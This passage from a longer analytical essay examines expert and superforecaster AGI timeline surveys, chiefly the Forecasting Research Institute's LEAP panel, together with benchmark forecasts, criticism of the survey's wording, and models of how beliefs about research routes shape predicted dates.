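If the overall chance of AGI rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057, so conditioning makes the median look about seven years earlier. This is an approximation, because it multiplies the medians of separate answers. The median of everyone's own overall dates could be somewhat different if the people who doubted AGI most also gave the latest years.

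The condition has a larger effect on the most skeptical panelists. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance before 2100 has no overall 50% date this century, but in LEAP still has to name a year assuming AGI arrives. That person might answer 2060, only slightly later than average, but might have answered "never" at the 50% level in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

The summary also contains two definitions of AGI. The main text's definition, given earlier, compares AI with a 90th-percentile professional and limits its cost. A footnote instead refers to the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. Top human performance is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile, so a panelist with the footnote in mind could reasonably give a later year. The main text presents its definition as the one in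 the question, and the footnote may be only a careless paraphrase.

The summary gives no earlier LEAP date for AGI, so readers can't tell whether 2050 is sooner or later than these panelists would have said a year earlier. Its title refers to updated timelines, but the question the institute repeated from 2025 was about AI's impact on society.

### How the groups differed

The summary reports several other forecasts by group. Two use a benchmark from the research organization METR, which measures the longest software tasks an AI system can complete at a set success rate, with length defined as the time a human expert would need. Another uses forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology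 of the millennium, such as agriculture.

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | – |
| Median year, if they do | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest tasks with 80% success by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Average impact level by 2040, among people who also answered in 2025 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
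| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

The summary gives no AGI date for the public, but the public expected the eight-hour milestone seven years later than the experts did.

Superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and the eight-hour milestone, but expected AI to change society slightly less by 2040. The three-year difference in AGI dates could be due to chance, because there were only about 60 superforecasters.

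The forecasts about METR's benchmark imply that experts expected progress to slow sharply. When the survey opened, the longest tasks that AI systems completed 80% of the time were ones that took a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, more than doubling in about eight months. Reaching eight hours would take only slightly more than one further doubling, but the median expert didn't expect that until 2030, and superforecasters didn't expect it until 2028.

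Several things could explain this. Some experts may have expected a shortage of chips or electricity, while others may have thought that long tasks need an ability that larger models won't acquire. Some may have left room for error. Their answers about blockers should help distinguish these explanations. If the experts who named a shortage gave late dates for both eight-hour tasks and AGI, this would suggest that the same belief influenced both forecasts.

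On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to three hours and six minutes. That nearly matched what the median expert had expected by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a similar, earlier case. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

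The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. One reader replied that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. That makes the jump less impressive, but the experts' forecast was still far too low.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. This is some reason, though not a strong one, to suspect that LEAP's dates for AGI are also too late. The definition requires AI to outperform professionals in every non-physical occupation, and people can underestimate progress in programming without underestimating progress in law or management.

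### What a question about 2040 can measure

According to the summary, panelists considered "the factors that will enable or block AGI by 2040". This phrase is ambiguous, since a panelist could either assume that AGI exists by 2040 and name what made it possible or, without assuming that AGI will exist, name whatever is likely to help or hinder it by then.

The choice of reading matters most for panelists who predict late dates for AGI. Suppose a panelist is convinced that AGI needs a discovery that will take until 2070. On the first reading, they should name that discovery as the enabler, because AGI by 2040 would require it to come early. On the second, they might name no enabler, because nothing likely to happen by 2040 would be enough. An analyst who sees only the ticked boxes could then mistake a firm belief about the route for a lack of opinion.

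The median forecasts imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a typical expert would be explaining an unlikely outcome when naming what could enable AGI by 2040, and the expected outcome when naming what could block it. The blocker answers are therefore the more promising place to look for a link with predicted dates.

Asking about blockers also removes an ambiguity in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where people could tick "faster computing hardware" whether they expected enough chips or too few. In LEAP, the first group can name chips as an enabler and the second can name them as a blocker. If the two groups predict different dates, combining their answers could hide the link between views on hardware and predicted dates.

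The options may also fit panelists' views better than Müller and Bostrom's did, depending on how the institute wrote them. In an earlier wave, it asked panelists to describe AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then used the most common answers to build a forecasting question for the next wave. A list made this way contains views that panelists hold, though it can miss unusual ones.

A forecast of high impact can't substitute for an early AGI date in such an analysis. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at level 9 or above, well over the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the median forecasts. Averages and medians aren't strictly comparable, because a few very confident people can raise an average. Still, the difference suggests that some experts think AI could have as much impact as the invention of agriculture without meeting the institute's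 definition of AGI. Those experts might name different causes for high impact and for AGI.

### How large a link LEAP could detect

An analyst needs each panelist's answers to test whether the enablers and blockers they name are linked to the dates they predict. Group medians aren't enough, for the same reason that Müller and Bostrom's four groups weren't.

LEAP should be far more sensitive than that survey. Murphy and colleagues divide the variation in experts' forecasts into each person's own uncertainty, shown by the width of their range, and disagreement between people, shown by how far apart their central estimates are. Across all questions in the first three waves, each accounted for roughly half of the variation.

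If the same holds for AGI, experts should disagree with one another about as much as the median expert is unsure. The median expert's middle 50% of probability covers 2039 to 2065, or 26 years. A similar spread in experts' central dates would mean a standard deviation of about 19 years, assuming a bell curve, compared with 153 years in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

Suppose that 277 experts answered, as in wave 2, and that half of them named a particular blocker. Chance alone would typically produce a gap between the two halves of

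19 × √(1/138.5 + 1/138.5) ≈ 2.3 years.

A gap of about 4.5 years would then be statistically significant, and the survey would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of about 6.5 years. The corresponding figure for whole brain emulation in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 73 years. Testing ten factors with the Bonferroni correction would raise the gap required for a four-in-five chance of detection to about 8.5 years. Testing a single factor with only the 58 superforecasters would require a gap of about 14 years.

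The improvement comes mostly from requiring the year to be before 2100, which prevents an answer like 3000 from outweighing everyone else's. But this condition also means that some of the doubt about a route will show up in the probability instead of the year. Suppose Clara and David both give 2045 as their median year for AGI, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. Clara thinks present methods will probably work and gives AGI a 95% chance before 2100. David thinks they will probably fail and gives it a 40% chance. Their years are the same, but Clara's overall chance of AGI by 2045 is 47.5% and David's is 20%.

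The analyst should therefore also calculate and compare each person's overall chance of AGI by a fixed year, perhaps 2040 to match the enabler question. But a correlation between the two answers would be partly built in, because people who doubt AGI by 2040 will naturally name more blockers. It also would not show that beliefs about the blockers had led to the dates.

Asking each panelist for two dates under different assumptions would better separate cause from effect. LEAP already does this for other subjects. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (wave 10, June and July 2026), panelists forecast each outcome under both slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid.

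The institute could likewise ask panelists when they expect AGI if computing costs stop falling in 2028, or if nobody finds a better learning method by 2035. The difference between a panelist's two dates would show how much that factor matters to their forecast, as the question about extra funding did at AGI-09. The main drawback is that ten factors would require at least ten more dates from every panelist, and many panelists may never have considered the factors separately.

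If the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about enablers again, analysts could check whether those who change their minds about a blocker also change their dates. The institute made a similar comparison in wave 8, when it matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters to those they had given in wave 1. The experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 had risen by only 0.2 levels, but 15% of participants had moved up by more than one level and 11% had moved down. Neither the summary of wave 10, which covers AI's benefits, nor that of the following wave, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports a new date for AGI.

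### Criticism of the scenario question

In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at that point. A November 2025 forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, criticized both the descriptions and how the institute reported the results.

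The first objection was that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and book a week's family holiday as well as a good travel agent. Household robots can make coffee and load some dishwashers. The post called this nearly AGI or AGI outright, and argued that the lowest option should be a future in which progress more or less stagnates, because otherwise the descriptions might lead respondents to treat rapid progress as normal.

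Calling the slow scenario AGI is an exaggeration, because its AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems and writes novels that need heavy rewriting. Such a system would fail the institute's definition of AGI in many occupations. But the worry about anchoring is reasonable, because people often judge a quantity by the range they are shown.

One of the LEAP report's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" also covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that the survey had other questions for extreme outcomes. Some panelists had objected that the slow scenario had already happened. The post's author was not persuaded, because the lowest option's description can still influence people who are told how to use it. Only a comparison with a differently worded version could show how large the effect is. The LEAP author said that the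 panel includes tests of framing and that the institute would publish more about them.

Wording can matter a great deal in the institute's surveys. The post cites one from 2023 in which the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. The LEAP author considered this a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities. That is probably right, because few people have a feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. The dates for AGI involve much larger probabilities, so there is no reason to expect an effect of that size on them.

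The second objection was about arithmetic. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Those are different quantities. For example, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, that 80% of the panel would recognize it if it happened, and that 15% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. The expected share of the vote is

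0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%,

more than twice the probability. The two are equal only in special cases, such as when the whole panel is certain to agree on what happened.

The institute accepted this point but kept the scenarios. By 2 December 2025 it had changed its report and public announcement to describe the 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the scenario.

### Whether the criticism affects the AGI dates

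The AGI question in wave 8 is about the chance that more than half of the panel agrees. The 80% is therefore a probability, and the mistake about vote shares doesn't apply.

The forecast is still the probability of a vote, but the institute's summary doesn't always make this clear. The heading above the results reads, in part, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". It leaves out the vote and the condition that AGI is recognized before 2100, though the paragraphs below include both. A journalist who copied the heading would imply a 50% chance by 2050, when the overall chance is 40%.

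Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the institute's post on wave 5 lost nuance from the full report about when AI would outperform superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its complaint is still a reason not to treat the short post on wave 8 as a complete account of what panelists thought.

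The objection to the slow scenario bears indirectly on the predicted dates. The AGI question doesn't list scenarios, but wave 8 also asked when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would occur. Panelists who had just read a vivid description of rapid progress may have found early AGI easier to imagine. The enabler question mentions 2040, which might similarly lead an undecided panelist to see AGI by then as a serious possibility. Randomizing the question order would show whether either effect is real.

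The scenarios matter more in wave 10 because panelists had to assume that one of them came true. If the institute kept its original descriptions, even the "slow" scenario includes considerable progress, and the panel gave no forecast for a world where AI stagnates.

The dispute also shows that the panel may struggle to agree that AGI exists. The post's author regarded the slow scenario as almost AGI, while some panelists thought it had already come true. If people disagree this much about existing systems, a system could meet the institute's definition for years before most panelists accept that it does. Two panelists who agree on how AI will develop could therefore give different dates because one trusts their colleagues' judgment less.

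The vote may never take place, because LEAP is due to end in 2028, 22 years before the median expert's date. Unless the institute extends it, most of these forecasts concern what the panel will think at a date after it has ended.

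## The reasons forecasters give for early and late dates

Written explanations can show whether a person's opinion of a research approach influenced their forecast, while tick-box answers record only which approaches they favor. In the first three waves of LEAP, held in 2025, panelists explained their answers in writing. Those who expected slow progress often argued that today's kind of AI system could not do what the question described, while those who expected fast progress mostly thought that improved versions of it could. None of these waves asked when AGI would exist, so the explanations connect beliefs about research approaches to the expected pace of progress, not to a predicted year for AGI.

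### What LEAP's panelists wrote

Members of the public wrote almost two-thirds of the 1.7 million words that Murphy and colleagues analysed. Expert explanations averaged 92 words, enough for one or two arguments.

For each question, Murphy and colleagues compared the explanations given for high and low forecasts and described the arguments on which the two sides differed. They used words such as "most", "many" and "frequently" instead of counts to describe how common an argument was. Readers can't tell whether 50% or 90% of low forecasters doubted current architectures, or how many high forecasters had the same doubt but didn't mention it.

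The disagreement over architectures is clearest in a question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved. Panelists estimated the probability that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than about 30%.

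Most high forecasters thought that incremental improvements to language models would be enough, especially if mathematicians worked with them and used proof-checking software. Low forecasters often argued that language models could not do this kind of work at all. Several wanted new architectures, such as neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities also had reasons unrelated to AI architecture. Many noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, which they thought made success by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible however good the AI was. One panelist set a ceiling of 60% because they doubted that anybody could solve these problems. A low forecast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster doubted language models.

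Later results have weakened some of the low forecasters' arguments. Several had noted that AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also lists a recent AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which are the subject of one of the Millennium problems. Such results make it hard to argue that AI can't do original mathematics. Doubters could still reply that the newer systems are a different kind of AI from the one they were judging in 2025.

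The second relevant question was about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. People who expected rapid progress cited steady gains from larger models, more data and more computing power, and the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. People who expected slow progress often thought even the moderate scenario would require a major change in AI technology, which they considered unlikely in the near term.

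Here too, other reasons led to the same forecast. Some panelists expected an energy shortage to limit progress, which even someone with complete confidence in language models could believe. Others doubted that AI would become reliable enough. The most common doubt was about robots, which appear in all three scenarios, so a panelist could expect AI to match human thinking by 2030 and still reject the rapid scenario. A few distrusted the people making bold predictions, citing Elon Musk's repeated promises about self-driving cars.

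Panelists also drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One thought that nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another considered the progress of the past three years "qualitatively immense" and thought five more years could produce highly autonomous systems.

The second panelist put the median date for AGI at 2030 and called this "mostly an intuitive guess". Other forecasters may likewise start with an intuition that progress will be slow and then look for a respectable argument, and doubts about architecture are an obvious choice. The panel also awards prizes for the best explanations, which may encourage people to write the most convincing case instead of describing how they reached their number. So the explanations show that people who doubt present methods tend to give low forecasts, but not that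 the doubts came first.

### How much beliefs about the route could explain

Even if every panelist stated their real reasons, beliefs about the route could account for only part of the spread in forecasts. For many questions, panelists gave a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, combined the curves into one distribution, and divided its variance (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts:

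total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's averages.

Suppose one panelist's forecast for AGI averages 2040 and another's averages 2060, each with a standard deviation of ten years. The variance within each forecast is 10² = 100. Each average lies ten years from their midpoint, so the variance between the forecasts is also 100, and disagreement accounts for half of the total. The split among LEAP's experts was almost the same, with 49% of the variance within forecasts and 51% between them. Among the public, 37% of the variance was within forecasts, so members of the public were surer of their own views, relative to how much they disagreed, than the experts were.

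If the same split holds for AGI dates, about half the variation comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Beliefs about which approach will lead to AGI would then explain only about an eighth of the total variation if they explained a quarter of the disagreement. A correlation between experts' chosen approaches and their central dates can't measure the half that comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

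But some of that uncertainty may be about which approach will lead to AGI. Suppose Eva thinks there is an even chance that present methods will suffice, and expects AGI in 2035 if they do and in 2065 if they don't. Her forecast has a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years, all of it due to her doubt about present methods. That doubt wouldn't show if she had to pick one approach from a list, but she could describe it in a written explanation.

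Murphy and colleagues plan to look for "schools of thought" by grouping people who give similar forecasts across many questions and then comparing their explanations. This would be a better test than checking whether one argument accompanies one forecast. If doubts about architecture affect forecasts, people who express them should give low forecasts for several tasks that depend on new ideas, not just for the Millennium problems, where the prize rules complicate the answers.

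### RAND's account of the scaling dispute

Sarma and colleagues associate confidence in scaling with the earliest dates. In their account, a forecaster's position results from views on three disputes, over scaling, how quickly AI would spread through the economy, and how fast it would improve once it became very capable.

Supporters of scaling can point to measurable trends. Sarma and colleagues consider growth in computing power, investment in AI and scaling laws to be informative about the future. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by at least 3. They multiply these factors to get annual growth in "effective compute" of about 11 times, which they round down to 10. At that rate, developers would have the equivalent of 1,000 times as much computing power after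 three years.

But such a calculation gives an AGI date only if the forecaster also assumes how much effective compute AGI needs. Models that forecast AGI from computing trends therefore depend on a belief about how AGI will be reached. Sarma and colleagues report that these models and prediction markets place AGI in the 2030s, compared with 2047 for HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The gap may arise partly because the survey included people who doubt that more computing power will be enough, though the definitions also differ.

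Doubters can question what benchmark scores mean. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that models have sometimes seen test questions during training. A high score may reflect memory or narrow preparation. Genewein and colleagues think progress under the present paradigm could reach its limits by the end of the decade, but they consider it equally possible that progress will continue without major obstacles. They think developers may overcome a shortage of good training data by training AI systems on data the systems generate themselves.

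According to Sarma and colleagues, people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. This matches what the LEAP panelists wrote about the years since ChatGPT. It also suggests that more data of the same kind won't settle the dispute soon, because each side already has a way to interpret it.

Sarma and colleagues based their camps and dates on arguments, not a poll. Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did most of the drafting, while the human researchers gave directions, checked facts and revised the text. Some errors remained. For example, the summary describes the survey question on full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, but the question was about when full automation would be possible. Human authors make such mistakes too, but a language model summarizing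 a debate may also repeat the usual account of it, which could partly explain why the camps and dates match so well.

### Researchers who doubt language models

Individual researchers' statements fit that pattern less well. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins all think that AGI needs something other than larger language models, but each favors a different alternative. Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles, and Hawkins founded Numenta, a company that builds AI based on theories of the brain. The table compares their views, as stated by late 2025, with those of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose companies have relied heavily on scaling.

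| Researcher or executive | Favored route | Stated expectation |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Deep learning systems that learn how the world works instead of predicting text | At least a decade and probably much more; five to ten years if everything goes well |
| Sutton | Reinforcement learning by agents that learn from their own experience | 25% chance that we will understand intelligence by 2030 |
| Chollet | Deep learning combined with program synthesis, in which AI writes a new program for each problem | About five years, revised from about ten |
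| Hawkins | Principles taken from the repeated circuits of the brain's cortex | A few years, on an optimistic view |
| Amodei | Present methods, improved and scaled up | 2026 or 2027 |
| Altman | Present methods, improved and scaled up | Probably by January 2029 |

Chollet thinks language models lack something essential, yet his date of about 2030 is only a year or two later than Altman's. He also halved his estimate of the time left until AGI while still believing that it needs program synthesis. His date seems to depend less on whether something is missing than on how soon he thinks researchers can supply it.

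The four doubters are less uniformly optimistic than they may appear in the table. LeCun has said that his best case of five to ten years is almost certain not to happen, because researchers always run into unforeseen obstacles. In his more considered answer, he gives no latest date, so it would be misleading to count him among those who expect AGI soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also said five to ten years in August 2025, but he gave it as his actual expectation, "possibly the lower end of that".

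Sutton's estimate is about when people will understand intelligence, which could be years before anybody builds an intelligent machine. It also leaves a 75% chance that this understanding will come after 2030 or never. Hawkins was talking about a machine that thinks like a human, which might not meet any of the surveys' definitions of AGI.

These four are also unusual because each leads work on the replacement he recommends. Someone who devotes a career to a research programme has reason to think it can succeed within that career, and an ambitious but reachable date helps to attract colleagues and money. Many of the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted scaling may have had no replacement in mind, so they would be waiting for someone to identify one. Chollet has already described his and is waiting for researchers to finish developing it.

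Four rival programmes give the field several chances of reaching AGI early, even though they can't all have found the one missing ingredient unless AGI combines their ideas. Suppose an outsider thinks each programme has only a 10% chance of producing AGI by 2035, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The outsider can therefore think every one of these researchers is overconfident and still take an early date seriously.

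### Whether a missing idea means a long wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that AGI does not have to be far off even if it needs a new paradigm. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer architecture behind language models in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024.

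He then asks how far back along this path researchers would have to go to find a different route to AGI. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace language models, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else. LeCun's change would be about as large as the invention of the transformer, and Marcus's perhaps as large as deep learning itself.

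To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If T is the number of years since the last comparable change, a common version of the rule gives

chance of waiting more than t years = T / (T + t).

The chance is 50% when t equals T and 75% when t is a third of T. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so there is an even chance of a comparable change within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which was 16 years old, the same calculation gives 16 years and a little over five. These match the figures in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, but the formula also gives a late date that the essay leaves out:

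| Size of the change needed | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the transformer | 2029 | 2035 | 2053 |
| Like deep learning | 2031 | 2042 | 2074 |

Alexander is right that needing a new paradigm doesn't by itself justify ignoring the next decade. Under his rule, a breakthrough before 2032 is a serious possibility, even if it has to be as large as deep learning. But the rule also gives a one-in-four chance that the breakthrough won't come until after 2074, so it supports a wide range of dates more than an early one.

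It also has the odd property that each year without a comparable change moves the median date two years later. If no such change comes by 2027, transformers will be ten years old and the median for their successor will be 2037 instead of 2035.

One objection is that Alexander chose the landmarks because they led to successful language models, so the list leaves out expert systems, Japan's Fifth Generation project and other programmes that once looked promising. Somebody who had counted those as paradigms would have expected AGI several times already. The list also includes a gap of 43 years between networks with several layers and modern deep learning. In 1980, 13 years into that gap, Lindy's Law would have put the median for the next landmark at 1993, which was 17 years too early. The rule still gave a 30% chance of waiting at least until 2010, so this is not a clear failure, but it shows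 that a median of this kind is of little use for planning.

Landmarks may also be the wrong thing to count. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. This may help the case for an early date, since small improvements arrive steadily and don't depend on exceptional researchers. But those gains measure reductions in the compute a system needs to reach a given level of performance, and a doubter could reply that small savings don't produce new kinds of ability.

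A more basic problem is that the next paradigm may not be the one AGI needs. The calculation gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer by 2029. If only half of such advances would lead to AGI, the chance of getting one that does by then falls to about 12%. If AGI needs two such advances, each with an independent 25% chance, the chance of having both by then is about 6%.

Alexander also has to explain why a new idea would lead to AGI soon after someone has it. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT. He thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and a new method could use the large data centers they have since built. This is plausible for a method that runs well on the same chips, but less certain for one that works very differently, as some designs modelled on the brain might.

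He expects companies to start looking seriously for alternatives once scaling stops working, and to find one after a few months of confusion, because researchers already have many proposals. A LEAP panelist quoted by Murphy and colleagues disagreed. The panelist argued that solving a Millennium problem would need new kinds of AI, and that the main delay would come from researchers who had succeeded with language models and had to accept that other approaches were worth their time. Neural networks were themselves out of favor for decades, so a long delay is possible. But today's companies compete much harder than university departments did in the 1970s, and a company that ignored a promising method would risk losing to a rival that tried it.

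The companies may also not notice that they need a new idea. Language models could keep improving on most tests while lacking an ability that AGI requires, so there would be no obvious moment when scaling failed. Continual learning may be one such ability. People learn from experience throughout their working lives, but developers usually stop training a language model before releasing it. LEAP's experts listed the lack of continual learning among the main limitations of AI.

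Some researchers think that no modification of today's training methods can produce a system that learns continually. Others think that companies could build one but have had little reason to, since they replace their models every few months anyway. Both groups would say that continual learning is missing, but only the second can estimate how long the engineering will take. The first group thinks it requires a new idea, and they can't use the age of the transformer or the size of the data centers to predict when somebody will have it.

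## Why a choice of approach and a predicted date can come apart

Two researchers can agree that AGI needs continual learning and still disagree by decades about when somebody will build it. A predicted date depends on at least two beliefs, one about which route leads to AGI and one about how long that route will take. Most surveys that asked about routes did not ask how long each would take.

### A sum over routes

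Suppose a forecaster lists the possible routes to AGI in such a way that exactly one of them is the route needed. The simplest list has two entries: either current methods are enough, or AGI needs something to replace them. The forecaster's probability of AGI by year t is then

The probability of AGI by date t is a sum over all routes. Each route contributes the probability that it is the one needed, multiplied by the probability that it delivers AGI by t if it is the one needed.

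Fiona, an imaginary expert, thinks there is a 40% chance that current methods are enough to reach AGI. If they are, she gives AGI a 60% chance by 2035, and if they aren't, a 20% chance. Her overall probability is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%. The table compares her with two other imaginary experts.

| Expert | Current methods are enough | AGI by 2035 if they are | AGI by 2035 if they aren't | AGI by 2035 overall |
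|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiona | 40% | 60% | 20% | 36% |
| George | 80% | 60% | 20% | 52% |
| Hannah | 40% | 60% | 50% | 54% |

George has twice as much confidence in current methods as Fiona but otherwise agrees with her, so he expects AGI sooner. Hannah doubts current methods as much as Fiona does, but she expects researchers to find a replacement soon, so she thinks AGI by 2035 is slightly more likely than George does. François Chollet seems to reason like Hannah, since he thinks language models lack something essential but expects AGI around 2030.

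If a survey asks whether current methods are likely to be enough, Fiona and Hannah both answer no and George answers yes. Fiona and Hannah give AGI by 2035 an average chance of 45%, seven points below George's estimate, but their own estimates differ by 18 points. An analyst who compared only the yes-or-no answers with these estimates would find a weak link and couldn't explain why it was weak.

In this model, confidence in current methods should affect a person's date more when they expect AGI to take much longer without those methods. For Fiona, ten extra points of confidence add 0.1 × (60% − 20%), or four points, to the chance of AGI by 2035. For Hannah, they add only one point, because she expects AGI almost as soon without current methods as with them. Someone who expected AGI equally soon either way could change their mind completely about current methods and keep the same date.

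Fiona and Hannah may disagree about whether today's AI can help find its successor. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of doubt about scaling, which holds that current systems can neither become AGI nor invent the designs that would, so people have to make the breakthrough themselves. Someone who accepts the first claim and rejects the second could expect scaling to fail as a route to AGI but greatly speed up the search for another one.

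Some forecasters multiply the probabilities of a series of necessary steps instead of adding the probabilities of different routes to AGI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) list necessary steps in software, hardware, and society and politics. They estimate the chance of each step by 2043, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply these to get a 0.4% chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They consider such AI a much higher bar than expensive superhuman AGI.

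Multiplying the probabilities of individual steps is right if every route to AGI requires every step. This is plausible for some obstacles, since a war that destroyed the world's chip factories would delay almost any approach. It is less plausible for software, where one approach may avoid a problem that stops another. If a route has five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A second, independent route with the same odds would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 31%. A forecaster who multiplies along a single route has therefore made a strong assumption about how AGI could be reached, even if nobody asked about it.

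### How naming a year changes the answer

Fiona thinks current methods probably aren't enough to reach AGI. She gives a 36% chance of AGI by 2035, and 24 of those 36 points come from futures in which current methods are enough. If an interviewer asks her to imagine that AGI exists by 2035 and to say what produced it, she should therefore give current methods a 67% chance (24/36). If the interviewer instead asks her to imagine that AGI still doesn't exist in 2035, her confidence that current methods are enough should fall to 25% (16/64).

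Fiona has not changed her mind. The earlier AGI arrives, the more likely it is that the quicker route worked. Hannah's answer would rise only from 40% to 44%, because she expects either route to be fairly quick.

This affects how to interpret answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's question about what would enable AGI by 2040. If panelists answered on the assumption that AGI does exist by 2040, many who doubt scaling should still have named computing power or larger models as enablers. A journalist who compared those answers with AAAI's 76% might conclude that experts had become more confident in scaling within a year, when people with the same beliefs would answer the two questions differently.

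Letting people tick several boxes loses even more information. If people ticked every route they gave at least a 20% chance, Fiona, George and Hannah would all tick both boxes. Respondents to the 2012–13 survey ticked nearly five options on average, so many of them may have recorded the same broad uncertainty while disagreeing about which option was most likely.

### Communities that share a route and a date

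Researchers who attend the same conference may favor the same approaches and expect similar dates, perhaps because they learn from one another or because the conference attracts people who already agree. If an analyst pools several such groups, the combined data can show a link between approach and date even if there is no link within any single group.

In the following made-up example, 100 people at each of two conferences say whether they expect whole brain emulation to lead to AGI. At each conference, those who do and those who don't give the same average date for AGI.

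| | Believers | Their average date | Non-believers | Their average date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First conference | 50 | 2040 | 50 | 2040 |
| Second conference | 10 | 2055 | 90 | 2055 |
| Pooled | 60 | 2042.5 | 140 | 2049.6 |

In the pooled data, believers expect AGI seven years earlier than non-believers only because most believers come from the more optimistic conference. Pooling can also hide a real link between belief and predicted date. If believers at both conferences gave dates seven years later than their colleagues, the two groups' pooled averages would be nearly identical, at 2049.5 and 2049.6.

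Statisticians call a third factor of this kind a confounder. Müller and Bostrom's data have the same structure, since the group with the most support for emulation also gave the earliest median date, and the group with none gave one of the latest. They found no relevant correlation, but two opposite effects could have cancelled each other out. The survey also could not detect a gap of several decades.

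*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey from the summer of 2018 that shows the size of such differences between communities most clearly. The researchers approached randomly chosen attendees at three conferences and received 164 complete replies. Of these, 119 came from ICML and IJCAI, two large general conferences held one after the other in Stockholm, and 45 from a conference on human-level AI (HLAI) in Prague. The Prague event brought together the annual AGI conference, a conference on biologically inspired designs and a workshop on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning.

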